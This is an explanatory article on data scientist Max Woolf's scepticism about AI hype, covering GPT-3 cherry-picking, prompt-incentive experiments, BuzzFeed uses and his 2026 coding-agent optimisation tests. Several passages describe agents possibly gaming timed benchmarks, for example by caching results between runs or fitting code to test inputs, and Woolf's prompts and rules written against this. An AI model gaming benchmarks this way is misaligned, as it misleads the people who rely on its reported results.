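# Max Woolf on AI Hype, AGI Claims and Benchmarks

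## 2020: Woolf's background and the case against GPT-3 demonstrations

Max Woolf is a data scientist and open-source developer who has written about text-generating AI since the days of GPT-2, a model OpenAI introduced in February 2019. The Gradient Podcast's *Max Woolf* (2022) described him as a data scientist at BuzzFeed in San Francisco, where he later used language models in his everyday work. His free software includes gpt-2-simple, a package for adapting GPT-2 to text the user supplies, and aitextgen, its successor according to PyPI's *aitextgen* page. He also posts as "minimaxir" on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and has compiled a list of the site's undocumented features.

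Woolf distrusts claims about AI that go beyond what ordinary use shows, but he also rejects the claim that language models are useless. He expressed an early version of this position in *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, a blog post of 18 July 2020, when people were excitedly sharing demonstrations of GPT-3 on Twitter.

### How the models produce text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user supplies a passage, called the prompt. The model computes which short chunks of text are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats until it reaches a length limit or a marker that means stop. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. At zero it always takes the most likely chunk, so the same prompt gives the same output. At higher settings it sometimes takes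 a less likely chunk, so the output varies and a user who dislikes one result can generate another.

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2, and it could generate passages twice as long. To generate tweets with GPT-2, a user normally finetuned it, or trained it further, on thousands of tweets. With GPT-3, a user could instead paste a few examples into the prompt, and the model would write more like them.

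A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score a model, though programmers also use the word for a timed workload that measures a program's speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Benchmark scores did little to settle what GPT-3 was good for, and most people had only the demonstrations to judge it by. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented with the model in June 2020, found it hard to say what a five per cent gain on a reading benchmark would mean to somebody writing fiction.

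### The demonstrations

Few people could try GPT-3 themselves. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and invited users from a waitlist to access it through an API, which let outside programs send prompts and receive text. Everyone else judged the model by what the invited users chose to post. Synced (2020) reported that Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, had repeatedly asked for access without getting it.

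Sharif Shameem, whose tweet set off much of the excitement, gave GPT-3 a description of a website layout and got back code that displayed it. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* recounts that soon after, he had it generating working apps in React, a toolkit for building web interfaces. Other users made a recipe generator, a comedy sketch generator and an all-purpose spreadsheet function. One developer took three hours to build an app that simulated conversations with historical figures, according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020).

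Some reactions went well beyond the apps. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* opened with a tweet by Arram Sabeti, a San Francisco developer and artist, who felt he was "seeing the future". In his *GPT-3* blog posts (2020), Sabeti added that "full AGI might not be too far away". Woolf attributed the mood to venture capitalists noticing Shameem's demonstration, after which the discussion spiralled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also uneasy about the hype. On 19 July, the day after Woolf's post, he said it was "way too much", Tech Brew reported.

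### Good examples and usual output

Woolf's main complaint was cherry-picking, the practice of showing only a system's best outputs, which leads viewers to overrate its usual quality. He thought the people posting demonstrations unintentionally implied that GPT-3 always wrote that well, though he did not accuse anyone of faking. Sabeti openly said he had picked the best of a few tries for about two thirds of his first examples. The practice was older than GPT-3. When OpenAI introduced GPT-2, it wrote that a good sample took a few tries, with reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and worse results on technical ones. Woolf had pointed out in 2019 that one of the company's showcase texts took 25 attempts.

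Woolf had been generating comic tweets with both models, and he estimated that 30-40% of GPT-3's were usable, against 5-10% of GPT-2's. Software developer Simon Willison's *12 items tagged "maxwoolf"* preserves one of the usable tweets, which begins "Data Science is a lot like Harry Potter, except there's no magic". Willison (2020) called the post insightful on the day it appeared and quoted the figures, along with Woolf's conclusion that a failure rate of 60-70% was "patently unsuitable for a production application". Woolf's practical example was the React code. If a component takes several seconds to generate and about three tries to come out right, a programmer may do better to write it by hand.

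A demonstration can be real and still mislead, as an illustrative calculation shows. It assumes that each try has a 35% chance of success, the middle of Woolf's range for GPT-3, and that the tries are independent.

- The average number of tries per usable output is 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9.
- The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.65 to the tenth power, about 1.3%. Somebody who generates ten outputs and posts the best will therefore have a usable one about 99% of the time.
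- A customer who gets a single try is let down 65% of the time, and a product that needs three good outputs in a row gets them about 4% of the time (0.35 cubed).

If 7.5% of GPT-2's outputs are usable, the best of ten is usable only about 54% of the time, but reading sixty outputs raises the chance of finding a usable one to 99%. A patient user could therefore have made either model look dependable, and a viewer who saw only the best outputs could not have told how far apart the two models were.

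The percentages are rough because they are one person's estimate of how many tweets were funny enough. Woolf's GPT-2 baseline was not constant either, since an earlier guide he wrote to making Twitter bots put the share of good GPT-2 tweets below 5%. The comparison also mixes finetuning with prompting. He finetuned GPT-2 on large files of tweets, whereas the GPT-3 prompt in his published tests held only fifteen tweets, which if anything makes GPT-3's lead more impressive.

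Branwen, who was far more enthusiastic about GPT-3 than Woolf, counted how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. With the largest GPT-2 it was 50 to 100. With GPT-3, once the prompt was right, it was about five and perhaps as few as three. This again reflects one reader's taste, in another genre, but it is close to Woolf's range and gives it some support. The 2020 rates are now out of date, and by February 2026 Woolf was reporting success with coding agents on much harder work.

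Woolf also published the kind of evidence he found missing from the demonstrations. He put his test prompts online with their outputs, which were "completely unedited and uncurated" unless marked otherwise, according to the notes copied at Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-3-experiments*. For each prompt he generated one text at temperature zero and ten at each of three higher settings. The files reproduced in uithub's *gpt-3-experiments* show uneven results. GPT-3 corrected a sentence's grammar even at high temperatures, but at every temperature it failed to apply an invented arithmetic rule, x @ y = x − y + 7. The prompt gave the rule and six worked cases, then asked for 6 @ 4. The answer is 9, but at temperature zero the model produced 24.

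Many of the temperature-zero files look much worse, with one sentence repeated down the page. Woolf had let the model continue past its first answer to see what would happen, so the repetition is poor evidence of how a finished product would behave.

### Speed, prompts, offence and cost

The rest of the post covered what short Twitter videos did not show. GPT-3 was slow. It was too large to fit on a single graphics processor, and users could wait long enough to wonder whether the app had broken. Woolf compared the experience to using Apple's Siri on a weak connection, when people give up and do the task themselves.

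Demonstrators also tended to leave out the prompt. This added some mystique, and many viewers wrongly assumed that the demonstrator had trained GPT-3 on special data. Everyone with access was using the same core model, and nobody outside OpenAI could build another. The prompt was almost the only part of a demonstration that was the demonstrator's own, and a rival could work it out by experiment. Woolf thought this would shock founders and the venture capitalists funding them. Companies usually set their machine learning apart with private data and models tuned for one purpose, and a start-up built on GPT-3 had neither. He acknowledged that OpenAI's planned finetuning feature might help.

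GPT-3 also produced offensive output. When asked to imitate @dril, an absurdist Twitter account, it generated racist and sexist text that Woolf spent a great deal of time removing. These were the only published files he curated, and he attached a warning that some of the generated tweets were worse than anything the real account had posted. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, had publicly criticised a GPT-3 tweet generator after getting antisemitic tweets from it. Woolf thought the risk depended on the task. He doubted that GPT-3 would generate a racist React component, though he still wanted developers to check. OpenAI had added a toxicity detector to its web page but not yet to the API, where an app would need one.

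OpenAI had not announced its prices, so no one outside the company knew what the service would cost. Woolf listed what a business would need to find out before using it, including the price per request, usage limits, typical delays, service guarantees and who owned the generated text. He guessed that the price would be high, possibly high enough to put most start-ups built on the model out of business.

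Woolf still called GPT-3 an objective step forward in text generation. By his figures, the share of usable tweets had risen between threefold and eightfold, and he found its average output far better than any other text generator's. He did not think it was a new paradigm or expect it to replace software engineers soon. But he wanted to use it in his own projects once the terms were clear, and he admitted that its success had reduced his interest in working on his GPT-2 tools.

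### Was the prompt to blame?

Branwen and Sabeti objected to judging GPT-3 by its failures. Sabeti wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Branwen argued the same point at length, comparing it to testing a child's intelligence. A child can easily fail a test on purpose or out of boredom, but can hardly ace one by accident. Similarly, a good output shows that the model has an ability, while a bad one may reflect a careless prompt or a badly chosen temperature.

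They had a good example. The developer Kevin Lacker had asked GPT-3 questions and received some absurd answers, including that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and that "there are three bonks in a quoit". Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then rewrote the prompt. He told the model that it was continuing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he gave two examples of nonsense.

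Sabeti extended that prompt and tried it on a longer list of questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it got wrong were ones nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate on a given morning. Early on, the model flagged a question about how hard drives work as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and the error went away.

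So the objection is a strong reply to anyone who says flatly that a model cannot do something. The same test also shows that a good prompt could take a lot of work and still leave many errors. Even with the prompt, GPT-3 dismissed "Where do people learn to play piano?" as nonsense, apparently because the prompt contained a joke about rocks learning the piano. It also answered that a person can walk to Mars.

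Woolf largely agreed with Branwen about prompts. He wrote that the real game with GPT-3 was designing complex prompts that would reliably force the output a user wanted. He objected to what people inferred from a success. Branwen's rule supports the claim that GPT-3 can do a task, but it doesn't establish how often the model will do it for a customer who types an ordinary request. Even Branwen's best figure for poems, one in three, came after he had found a prompt that worked.

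The rule does count against Woolf's numbers in one respect, because they reflect only the prompts he used and a better prompt might have raised them. But under this rule, unless the two sides agree beforehand on how many prompts a fair test allows, a defender can always ask for one more, and no number of failures would count against the model.

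## 2023 to mid-2025: useful models, unjustified AGI hype and doubts about agents

From 2023 on, Woolf tested popular claims about language models by measuring what the models produced. He usually set a specific task and a way to score it, which the argument over GPT-3's prompts had lacked. In May 2025 he wrote a long post about what he did and did not use the models for.

### Early tests of popular claims

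In 2020 Woolf guessed that GPT-3's price might put most start-ups built on it out of business, but the price later fell. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in 2021 and $0.02 from August 2022. On 1 March 2023 it opened an API for ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched the previous November, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens.

Woolf built three tools with the new API before judging it: a chatbot that talked like GLaDOS (the villain of the Portal video games), a classifier that sorted text into eight emotional states, and a generator of Magic: The Gathering cards. He spent about an hour on each prompt, for work he thought could take a skilled practitioner days or weeks to prototype. He published the code so readers could check he wasn't cherry-picking. He concluded that the API made most other text generators hard to justify, including his own aitextgen,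 and Willison quoted his remark that he did not envy start-ups "whose primary business is text generation right now". He also rejected the comparison with cryptocurrency and the metaverse, because generative text worked and people wanted it. The API's low price puzzled him, and one explanation he considered was that OpenAI was selling at a loss to hold off competitors.

By early 2024, people were claiming that a chatbot works better if the user offers it a tip. The evidence that spread online was that GPT-4 wrote longer answers after such an offer, but longer answers aren't necessarily better. In February 2024, Willison noted that Woolf had a "strong hunch" that tipping worked but thought it very hard to prove.

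To test it, Woolf asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT API, for stories exactly 200 characters long. This is hard for a model because tokens vary in length and it cannot easily count characters. He generated 100 stories with no incentive, then 100 for each of nine rewards and nine threats. The rewards included $500 and world peace, and the threats included a fine and death, the latter written in capital letters. He scored each batch by its mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, so a story of 250 characters scores 2,500 and one of 300 scores 10,000.

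Some incentives brought the stories closer to 200 characters. Woolf compared each batch with the one without incentives using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. Most batches did not differ reliably. A few passed the usual 5% threshold, but he declined to rely on them. He was right, because with eighteen incentives about one should pass by luck alone.

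He then had GPT-4 write a short news article for each of 100 combinations of reward and threat, either of which could be "none", and had GPT-4 grade the articles as a newspaper editor would. He found no pattern. The best score, 95 out of 100, came from promising to make the model's mother proud and threatening to fire it, two incentives that had done badly in the length test. Each combination had only one article, so chance could easily have produced the ranking. Woolf called the whole investigation inconclusive.

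Woolf (2025) later wrote in *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* that financial incentives have a "quantifiable positive impact" on a model's output. He linked to this experiment, which had not established that.

Woolf's January 2025 test gave clearer results. He wanted to know whether repeatedly asking a model to "write better code" would improve its code. He gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem he had written himself, because models had probably trained on the published coding tests and could recite the answers. Given a million random integers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The first answer was correct and took 657 milliseconds on his laptop, the baseline for later versions.

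In one series, Woolf repeated the three-word request. In the other, he began with detailed rules about optimisation, asked for a plan first, and told the model after most rounds that it had been fined $100 for falling short.

| Round | Speed with "write better code" | Speed with detailed rules and fines |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1x (baseline) | 59x |
| 1 | 2.7x | 9.1x, wrong digit sums |
| 2 | 5.1x, after Woolf's fixes | 65x, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
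| 3 | 4.1x | 100x, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
| 4 | 100x | 95x, with Woolf's earlier fix, correct |

The silly request worked, though not steadily. By the fourth round Claude had also added performance logging and other features of large business software that nobody had asked for. The detailed rules produced most of the gain at once and with much less code, but a subtle bug followed. Claude had switched to a fast method that adds up a number's hexadecimal (base-16) digits instead of its decimal digits, so it gives 1 for the number 16 when the right answer is 7. The three middle figures in that column are therefore speeds for a program that solved the wrong problem.

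This test used one model on one problem, and it does not isolate the effect of the fines, because the rules and the request for a plan changed too. The model had introduced Woolf to numba, a tool for speeding up Python that he had never used, but he still thought it took an experienced engineer to tell the model's good ideas from its bad ones. He did not expect LLMs to replace software engineers soon, and he complained about AI "hypesters" who treat the models as magic.

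### Useful models and unprofitable companies

Woolf's post of 5 May 2025 began as an attempt to write down his ethical position on generative AI, which he both criticised and used. Near the end, he claimed that LLM providers' costs are too high to give investors a positive return, but that LLMs still solve "meaningful and high impact" problems, though not on the scale that AGI hype would need to justify the spending.

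The two parts are consistent because a product can be valuable to its user even when the company selling it loses money. Suppose a labelling job saves a firm $1,000 of staff time. The firm pays the provider $10 and gains $990, while the provider spends $15 running the model and so loses $5, even before training costs. The firm would still buy at triple the price, so the provider's losses don't show that the work was worthless. Investors, however, have paid for something closer to AGI, and even a great many useful labelling jobs may not pay them back.

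Woolf made few dated remarks about AGI in these years, and this is the only place the term appears in the May post. He also said little about vendors' benchmarks. In January 2025 he cited coding benchmarks on which Claude scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the results matched his own experience.

He directed the two-part claim at Ed Zitron, a technology critic who writes a newsletter and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. In late April 2025, Zitron argued in *Reality Check* that OpenAI was a systemic danger to the technology industry and had no visible route to profit. The company had spent $9 billion in 2024 and lost $5 billion. Citing reports in The Information, he wrote that running its models would cost about $6 billion in 2025, while ChatGPT subscriptions would bring in about $8 billion. OpenAI's forecast of $125 billion in revenue for 2029 depended partly on agents that he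 thought barely worked and on new products that nobody had described.

Besides OpenAI's costs, Zitron pointed to Amazon. An analyst expected its cloud business to take in only $5 billion from generative AI in 2025, when Amazon planned $105 billion of capital spending. Zitron called LLMs "a $50 billion industry masquerading as a trillion-dollar panacea". He thought the AI companies had no way of reaching AGI, and he mocked journalists who took insiders' predictions as evidence for it. He was still calling AI a bubble in April 2026, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026).

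Woolf agreed with much of this. He accepted that the providers' economics were bad, though he gave no figures of his own, and he thought the AGI hype was unjustified. He objected to the idea that the industry is doomed because LLMs "have no real-world use". Zitron's own claim was weaker than that. He allowed that ChatGPT had "some degree of utility" and thought it understood clumsy questions better than Google Search did. But he attributed most of its popularity to relentless media coverage, and he wrote that the models were unreliable and still didn't do much.

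Their disagreement was therefore about how useful the models were, and about what a financial collapse would prove. Woolf's distinction between value and profit is a good answer to an argument from costs, but a weaker one to the Amazon figure, which concerns revenue. If businesses found these services as valuable as the spending implied, one would expect them to pay more. Woolf's examples don't settle this, since a script that runs once can save a company days of work and still bring the provider very little money.

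He also argued that LLMs would stay in use even if OpenAI and every other provider went under and nobody trained a better model again, calling them "a bell that can't be unrung". Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, which he considered comparable to ChatGPT. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq, which run models on their own hardware, could go on serving them. Demand would continue, and Woolf said these companies, which don't have to recover the cost of training, could make money on each request.

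This is enough to show that existing abilities could outlast the companies that made them popular. That would not rescue OpenAI's investors, and Woolf assumed for the sake of argument that the models would not improve further. He gave no financial figures for the hosting companies, and a reader on Hacker News objected that running such models at scale still cost too much for most uses. Zitron had dismissed DeepSeek because its low cost did nothing about OpenAI's own rising costs, an objection that is compatible with Woolf's view of the technology.

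### What the models did at BuzzFeed

Woolf's evidence that LLMs were useful came mostly from his job. He described three projects, all using Claude Sonnet through its API. He preferred APIs to the ChatGPT website because they let him set the temperature at or near zero and write the system prompt, which gives the model standing rules.

In the first project, BuzzFeed's curators had drawn up a new scheme of categories and subcategories for thousands of articles. There were no labelled examples to train a conventional classifier, so Woolf put the whole scheme into the system prompt, sent the model each article's details in turn and asked for the best match. In the second, he had already used other methods to sort articles by meaning into hundreds of unnamed groups. He gave the model five articles from each group and asked for a title and description that fitted all five.

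The third came from a writer who wanted to check grammar and punctuation, such as whether to use a dash, against BuzzFeed's style guide. Woolf pasted in the entire guide and told the model to cite the exact rules behind each answer. When he tested it, the citations were accurate and the rules were in the guide.

Woolf built a working prototype of each project in an hour or two, including testing. He estimated that the labelling job would otherwise have taken days, with much of that time spent labelling articles by hand. The prototype was about 80% of the way to a finished solution, and he admitted that the remaining 20% took longer. He also told colleagues to have a person check any odd-looking output, because the models still hallucinated.

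These successes are plausible and suit the technology, since the model was given the categories or the rules and a colleague could check the result. But Woolf gave no error rates. He called the labels "appropriate" and the cluster names "excellent", whereas in 2020 he had put a percentage on GPT-3's tweets. He had asked Claude to criticise a draft of the post in the style of a cynical Hacker News commenter, and one of the criticisms was that the BuzzFeed examples were too simple to improve on older language-processing methods. He responded by explaining how much longer those methods would have taken.

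Woolf got mixed results from using models to code. Claude wrote most of a script for arranging five images into one, and it suggested several good ideas for a program that logs a model's training to a database, though he expected that code to need work. It was less helpful with the data analysis that filled most of his day. He used polars, a fairly new Python library for handling tables, and models kept inventing polars functions based on those in pandas, an older and far more common library. The code looked right, so he had to search the documentation to discover the errors. He had also stopped using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, because switching between writing and reviewing broke his concentration.

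### Doubts about coding agents

A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so it can write, run, test and correct code. Claude Code and Cursor were well-known examples. People often used them for vibe coding, which means building software by prompting a model and reading little or none of the code it writes. Woolf had "little desire to even experiment with" this.

Woolf thought agents were largely a new name for an older technique, in which a model identifies when a tool is needed, generates the input for it and uses the result. The 2022 ReAct paper had popularized this technique. He found no use for agents that earlier tools didn't already serve. He had also heard of people accidentally spending hundreds of dollars without solving their problem, which he compared to gambling. On Hacker News, he said he worried less about surprise bills than about getting too little for the money.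 He accepted vibe coding for quick personal apps, but thought it was unprofessional to knowingly ship substandard code in a serious project.

The complaint about new uses is the weakest of these. Woolf granted that models had become better at following instructions and handling long inputs, and that this had made agents more reliable. He had argued in 2020 that reliability was what separated a demonstration from a product, so an old technique that had become reliable could matter a great deal without any new use. The other two doubts were reasonable, but he was relying on other people's stories. One Hacker News reader pointed out that an "experienced LLM user" was judging tools he had not tried.

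tptacek (2025) gave a more technical reply in *As an experienced LLM user, I don't use generative LLMs often*, a Hacker News thread about the post, arguing that agents solve the problem Woolf had with polars. If the model invents a function, the program fails, the agent reads the error message and the model tries again, often without the user noticing. tptacek mixed up two of Woolf's complaints, because the tool Woolf had called distracting was Copilot. Woolf had also conceded in the post that agents should "on paper" fix his reliability problem, since they check their own work.

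Others in the thread raised three objections to the reply. The first was that Python reports a missing function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so a check before running may miss the mistake, and an agent has to run that line to find it. The second came from a user who had been pasting error messages back to OpenAI's models by hand, as an agent would do automatically, and found that the suggestions stopped improving after a certain point. The third was that the worst code runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

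Woolf's experiment that January had already produced both kinds of mistake. Several of Claude's programs crashed and he fixed them himself, though an agent could have tried to fix them using the error messages. The faulty digit sums caused no crash, so an agent would have caught them only if it or its user had tested the program on numbers whose digit sums were already known. The reply was therefore right about the polars functions, but it did not settle how much an agent could do for code that nobody checks.

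Woolf wrote that this was how he used LLMs "for now", and that it was entirely possible a post on Hacker News would completely change his mind about vibe coding. He did change his mind after trying the agents himself, as he wrote in a February 2026 post.

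## August 2025 to February 2026: the tests that changed Woolf's mind about coding agents

Woolf (2026) described those trials in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, a post of 27 February. It begins with a script for collecting information about YouTube videos and ends with machine learning libraries that he timed against well-known ones. He wrote that the hype in May 2025 had been out of proportion to the results he had seen "in personal usage". This slightly overstated the basis for his earlier doubts, because in May he had relied mostly on other people's stories about agents.

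Woolf was still suspicious of new models in the second half of 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, he complained in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5* that the marketing amounted to "it's better because it's better". He saw little explanation of why the model deserved a new major version number, and he expected its success to depend on "output vibe checks", users' informal impressions of its output. Another user pointed out that OpenAI's launch page did list scores on several benchmarks, but commenters had noticed that one of the launch charts had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%.

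In *Nano Banana Pro*, published in December, Woolf (2025) was similarly cautious about Google's new image model. The model cost far more per image than the original Nano Banana, and he thought it might not be the best option for every use.

### Mixed results before Opus 4.5

Woolf's first coding tests that autumn used gemimg, a small Python package he had written for generating images with Nano Banana. He gave the finished package to several models and asked them to find and fix problems. They added useful documentation and suggested tidier ways to write parts of the code.

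His colleagues were meanwhile recommending GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new model. It was no help with his data science work, where it produced notebooks that were far too long. It did better when Woolf wrote a specification for a new gemimg feature, which cut a grid of generated pictures into separate files, and asked Copilot to implement it. The code worked apart from some errors on points the specification had not covered, such as mixing up rows and columns, which he fixed with more specific prompts. The time saved made him more optimistic about agents, but "not nearly enough to become an AI hypester".

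Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, a few days before Thanksgiving. Woolf found the date "very suspicious" because companies often release disappointing products just before a holiday, when few people are paying attention. He had no holiday plans, so he tested the model.

### AGENTS.md and written specifications

Woolf first prepared an AGENTS.md file, which gives a coding agent instructions to read before it works on a project, much as a system prompt does for a chatbot. He could not find a Python version he liked, so he asked Opus 4.5 to write one, with the most important rules in capitals, and then added his own preferences. The agent had to use polars instead of pandas, keep passwords and API keys in a private file, avoid emoji and leave out comments that only restated the code. He reported that Opus obeyed every rule, and that the difference was obvious whenever he forgot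 the file.

His requests were long too. Anthropic's guide suggested short, open-ended prompts, but Woolf thought an agent behaves like a "literal genie" and cannot guess what a picky user wants. He wrote each request as a separate document, told the agent to implement it, reviewed the result himself and recorded which document had produced which code.

These habits make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Woolf had used Sonnet 4.5 before he had an AGENTS.md file, and he reported no test in which both models got the same file and the same task. He suspected that the file was the main difference between people who got good results from agents and those who got bad ones.

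Willison's experience also gives some reason for doubt. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) described using an early version of Opus 4.5 for two days on one of his own software projects, where it did most of the work on a large set of changes. When his access ran out, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He called Opus excellent but could not confidently say that his work had shown a meaningful difference between the two models. Single-digit gains on benchmarks didn't help him judge the difference either. He wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the old model and succeeded on the new one.

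By February 2026, Woolf was more definite about coding agents. Willison (2026) placed his post in a genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November" posts. This suggests that many programmers had noticed a change, but neither Willison nor Woolf had run a controlled comparison.

### From a YouTube scraper to Rust

Woolf began with a job he had done himself in 2021, so that he could judge the code. He asked Opus 4.5 for a Python script that would collect information on every video from a YouTube channel and store it in a database. The script worked the first time, on up to 20,000 videos, and he thought it was more robust than his old one. But it printed his YouTube API key in its log, where anyone who saw it could have copied it. Woolf added a rule to AGENTS.md and mostly blamed YouTube, whose documentation encourages programmers to put the key in the web address of each request.

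Nothing crashed, so this was the kind of mistake that some Hacker News readers had warned about in May.

Opus then analysed the data with polars, the library for which earlier models had kept making up functions, and built a small website showing each month's most popular videos. Woolf was surprised by how well this went, but he did not think a scraper and a website justified announcing that Opus 4.5 had changed everything. He moved on to harder tasks in Rust.

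Rust is a programming language known for its speed and for catching many memory errors before a program runs. Models had less Rust code to learn from than Python or JavaScript, and had usually written it badly. For years Woolf had tested new models by asking for a Rust app that makes word clouds, pictures in which the most common words in a text appear largest. The results had always been too simple and half finished, even after more prompting.

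The word-cloud test mattered because Woolf had set it long before he had any opinion about Opus 4.5, and model after model had failed it. It was close to the kind of example Willison had asked for. With Opus 4.5, Woolf got a working word-cloud library that also ran in a web browser and had features his own Python version lacked, such as rotating words to any angle. But he had changed the test from a single-sentence prompt to a long list of requirements followed by several rounds of corrections. After reading the post, Willison tried something closer to the original and reported that Claude Code built a Rust word-cloud tool for him.

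Three other Rust projects show what the agent could do and where it still needed help.

**icon-to-image** turns the symbols in an icon font into pictures of any size. Woolf gave Opus eleven requirements, and it met all of them on the first attempt. One requirement, to use the text-drawing library fontdue, was a mistake. Woolf remembered fontdue doing well on a speed benchmark, but it was fast partly because it drew curves incompletely, which left visible straight edges on large icons. Opus looked up the problem online and switched to another library. After about ten prompts, the package was roughly ten times as fast as the Python version Woolf had written in 2021.

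**miditui** is a music editor that runs in a text terminal. Opus could not see the screen or test what it had built, and the interface had many bugs. For example, clicks landed in the wrong place after a user scrolled. Woolf had spent five years as a software tester, so he found the bugs by using the program, described them to Opus and sometimes attached a screenshot. Opus fixed them easily. Woolf doubted that he would have avoided similar bugs if he had written the editor himself.

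**ballin** simulates bouncing balls in a terminal, drawing them with Braille characters. Opus got it working in one attempt. Woolf had expected it to handle a few hundred balls, and it handled more than 10,000. Upgrading its physics library later made the program crash. The errors seemed to come from the library, but Woolf did not know the agent's code well enough to build a small example proving this, so he could not file a proper bug report.

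### How the agents made code faster

In February 2026 Woolf tried something he thought more useful, speeding up the algorithms that data scientists use every day. His January 2025 experiment had shown that a model could make a program much faster but also introduce errors that were easy to miss. He now wanted to know whether agents could keep improving code against benchmarks (here, timed workloads) while still getting the right answers.

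He used GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, along with Anthropic's Opus. Each project started with the same eight prompts:

1. Write the library, then create benchmarks with data sizes typical of real use.
2. Clean up the code and make further optimisations.
3. Look for weaknesses in extreme cases, and describe each problem, a possible solution and its likely effect.
4. Use those findings to cut every benchmark to 60% of its running time or less, and repeat until the gains stop. Do not game the benchmarks by fitting the code to their particular inputs.
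5. Tune the code for different kinds of data and for the processor's cores, again aiming for 60%.
6. Make the library usable from Python.
7. Write Python benchmarks and compare the library with an existing package.
8. Tell the agent that it may have cheated, and have it bring the outputs closer to those of a trusted implementation.

The final prompt is meant to catch such silent errors. In a prediction task, for example, the agent would reduce the average difference between its predictions and the trusted library's.

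Woolf wrongly described the 60% target as "1.4x faster". A program that takes 60% as long is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast, while a 1.4x speedup would leave it taking 71% as long. The agents therefore had two conflicting targets, and the gap between them grows with each round. Two rounds at 60% give a speedup of about 2.8x, compared with just under 2x for two rounds at 1.4x. Woolf reported consistent gains of at least 2x to 3x.

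He then tried using the models one after the other. Codex optimised the code to the 60% target, and Opus optimised Codex's version to the same target. Opus then brought the outputs closer to those of the trusted implementation without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%. Codex often made the code 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and Opus then sped it up by an even larger factor. The icon and word-cloud libraries both became six times as fast overall.

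### The results

Woolf tested three of the new libraries on a MacBook Pro. UMAP reduces data with many columns to a few dimensions so people can plot it. HDBSCAN groups similar data points into clusters. Gradient-boosted trees make predictions by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones.

He also released a fourth library, nndex, so that sceptics could check at least one result. Given a vector (a list of numbers), nndex finds the most similar vectors in a collection. It first scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals the cosine of the angle between them. A higher value means a closer match. For example, the dot product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.

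| Agent-written library | Compared with | Speed relative to that library |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | fast-umap (Rust) | 2–10x |
| UMAP | umap (Python) | 9–30x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Rust) | 23–100x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Python) | 3–10x |
| Boosted trees | treeboost (Rust) | 1.1–1.5x |
| Boosted trees | XGBoost (Python) | 24–42x in training, 1–5x in prediction |
| nndex | numpy (Python) | 1–5x for single searches, on macOS |

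These are large gains over widely used software, but they are Woolf's own measurements from one computer. He had not released the first three libraries, so nobody else could repeat those tests. He said the outputs matched those of the established libraries "within similarity tolerance" but gave no figure for the tolerance. He accepted that many readers would not believe the numbers, writing "honestly, fair".

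The measured speedup also depends heavily on which library is used for comparison. The agent-written HDBSCAN was up to 100 times as fast as the Rust library but at most ten times as fast as the Python one. The Rust library was therefore a weak baseline, and the Python figure is more informative.

The boosted-tree results need even more care. In Woolf's first comparison, treeboost was four times as fast as the agents' code. He then told Opus 4.6 to optimise the code until it beat treeboost on every benchmark, and it did. The code improved on those workloads, but winning benchmarks the agent was told to win is weak evidence of how the code would perform on other data. A better check would use datasets of different sizes and shapes that the agent had never seen.

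The XGBoost figure looks odd beside it. If the workloads were similar, treeboost must have trained at least 16 times as fast as XGBoost (24 divided by 1.5). An existing library would then already have had most of the advantage that the table seems to credit to the agents. The workloads or settings may also have suited XGBoost badly.

Woolf knew that benchmarks could mislead without any deliberate cheating. An agent might store the result of one run and reuse it in the next, or run several benchmarks at once, making them compete for the processor. He eventually added rules against both to AGENTS.md. Rules like these make gaming less likely, but someone still has to inspect the code and time it on fresh data.

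### What nndex adds

The nndex result is easier to check because the code is public. It is also a hard test in one respect, since programmers have spent decades optimising the dot product. Numpy relies on BLAS, a family of highly tuned routines for such arithmetic. The agents' code first matched numpy's speed without BLAS. Woolf then had Opus add BLAS, and nndex became faster than numpy, by a wider margin when it ran many searches together. Both programs found the same nearest vectors, with practically identical similarity scores.

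This advantage existed only on macOS. The Windows and Linux versions of nndex had no BLAS support, and numpy still outperformed them. Woolf expected that to change soon.

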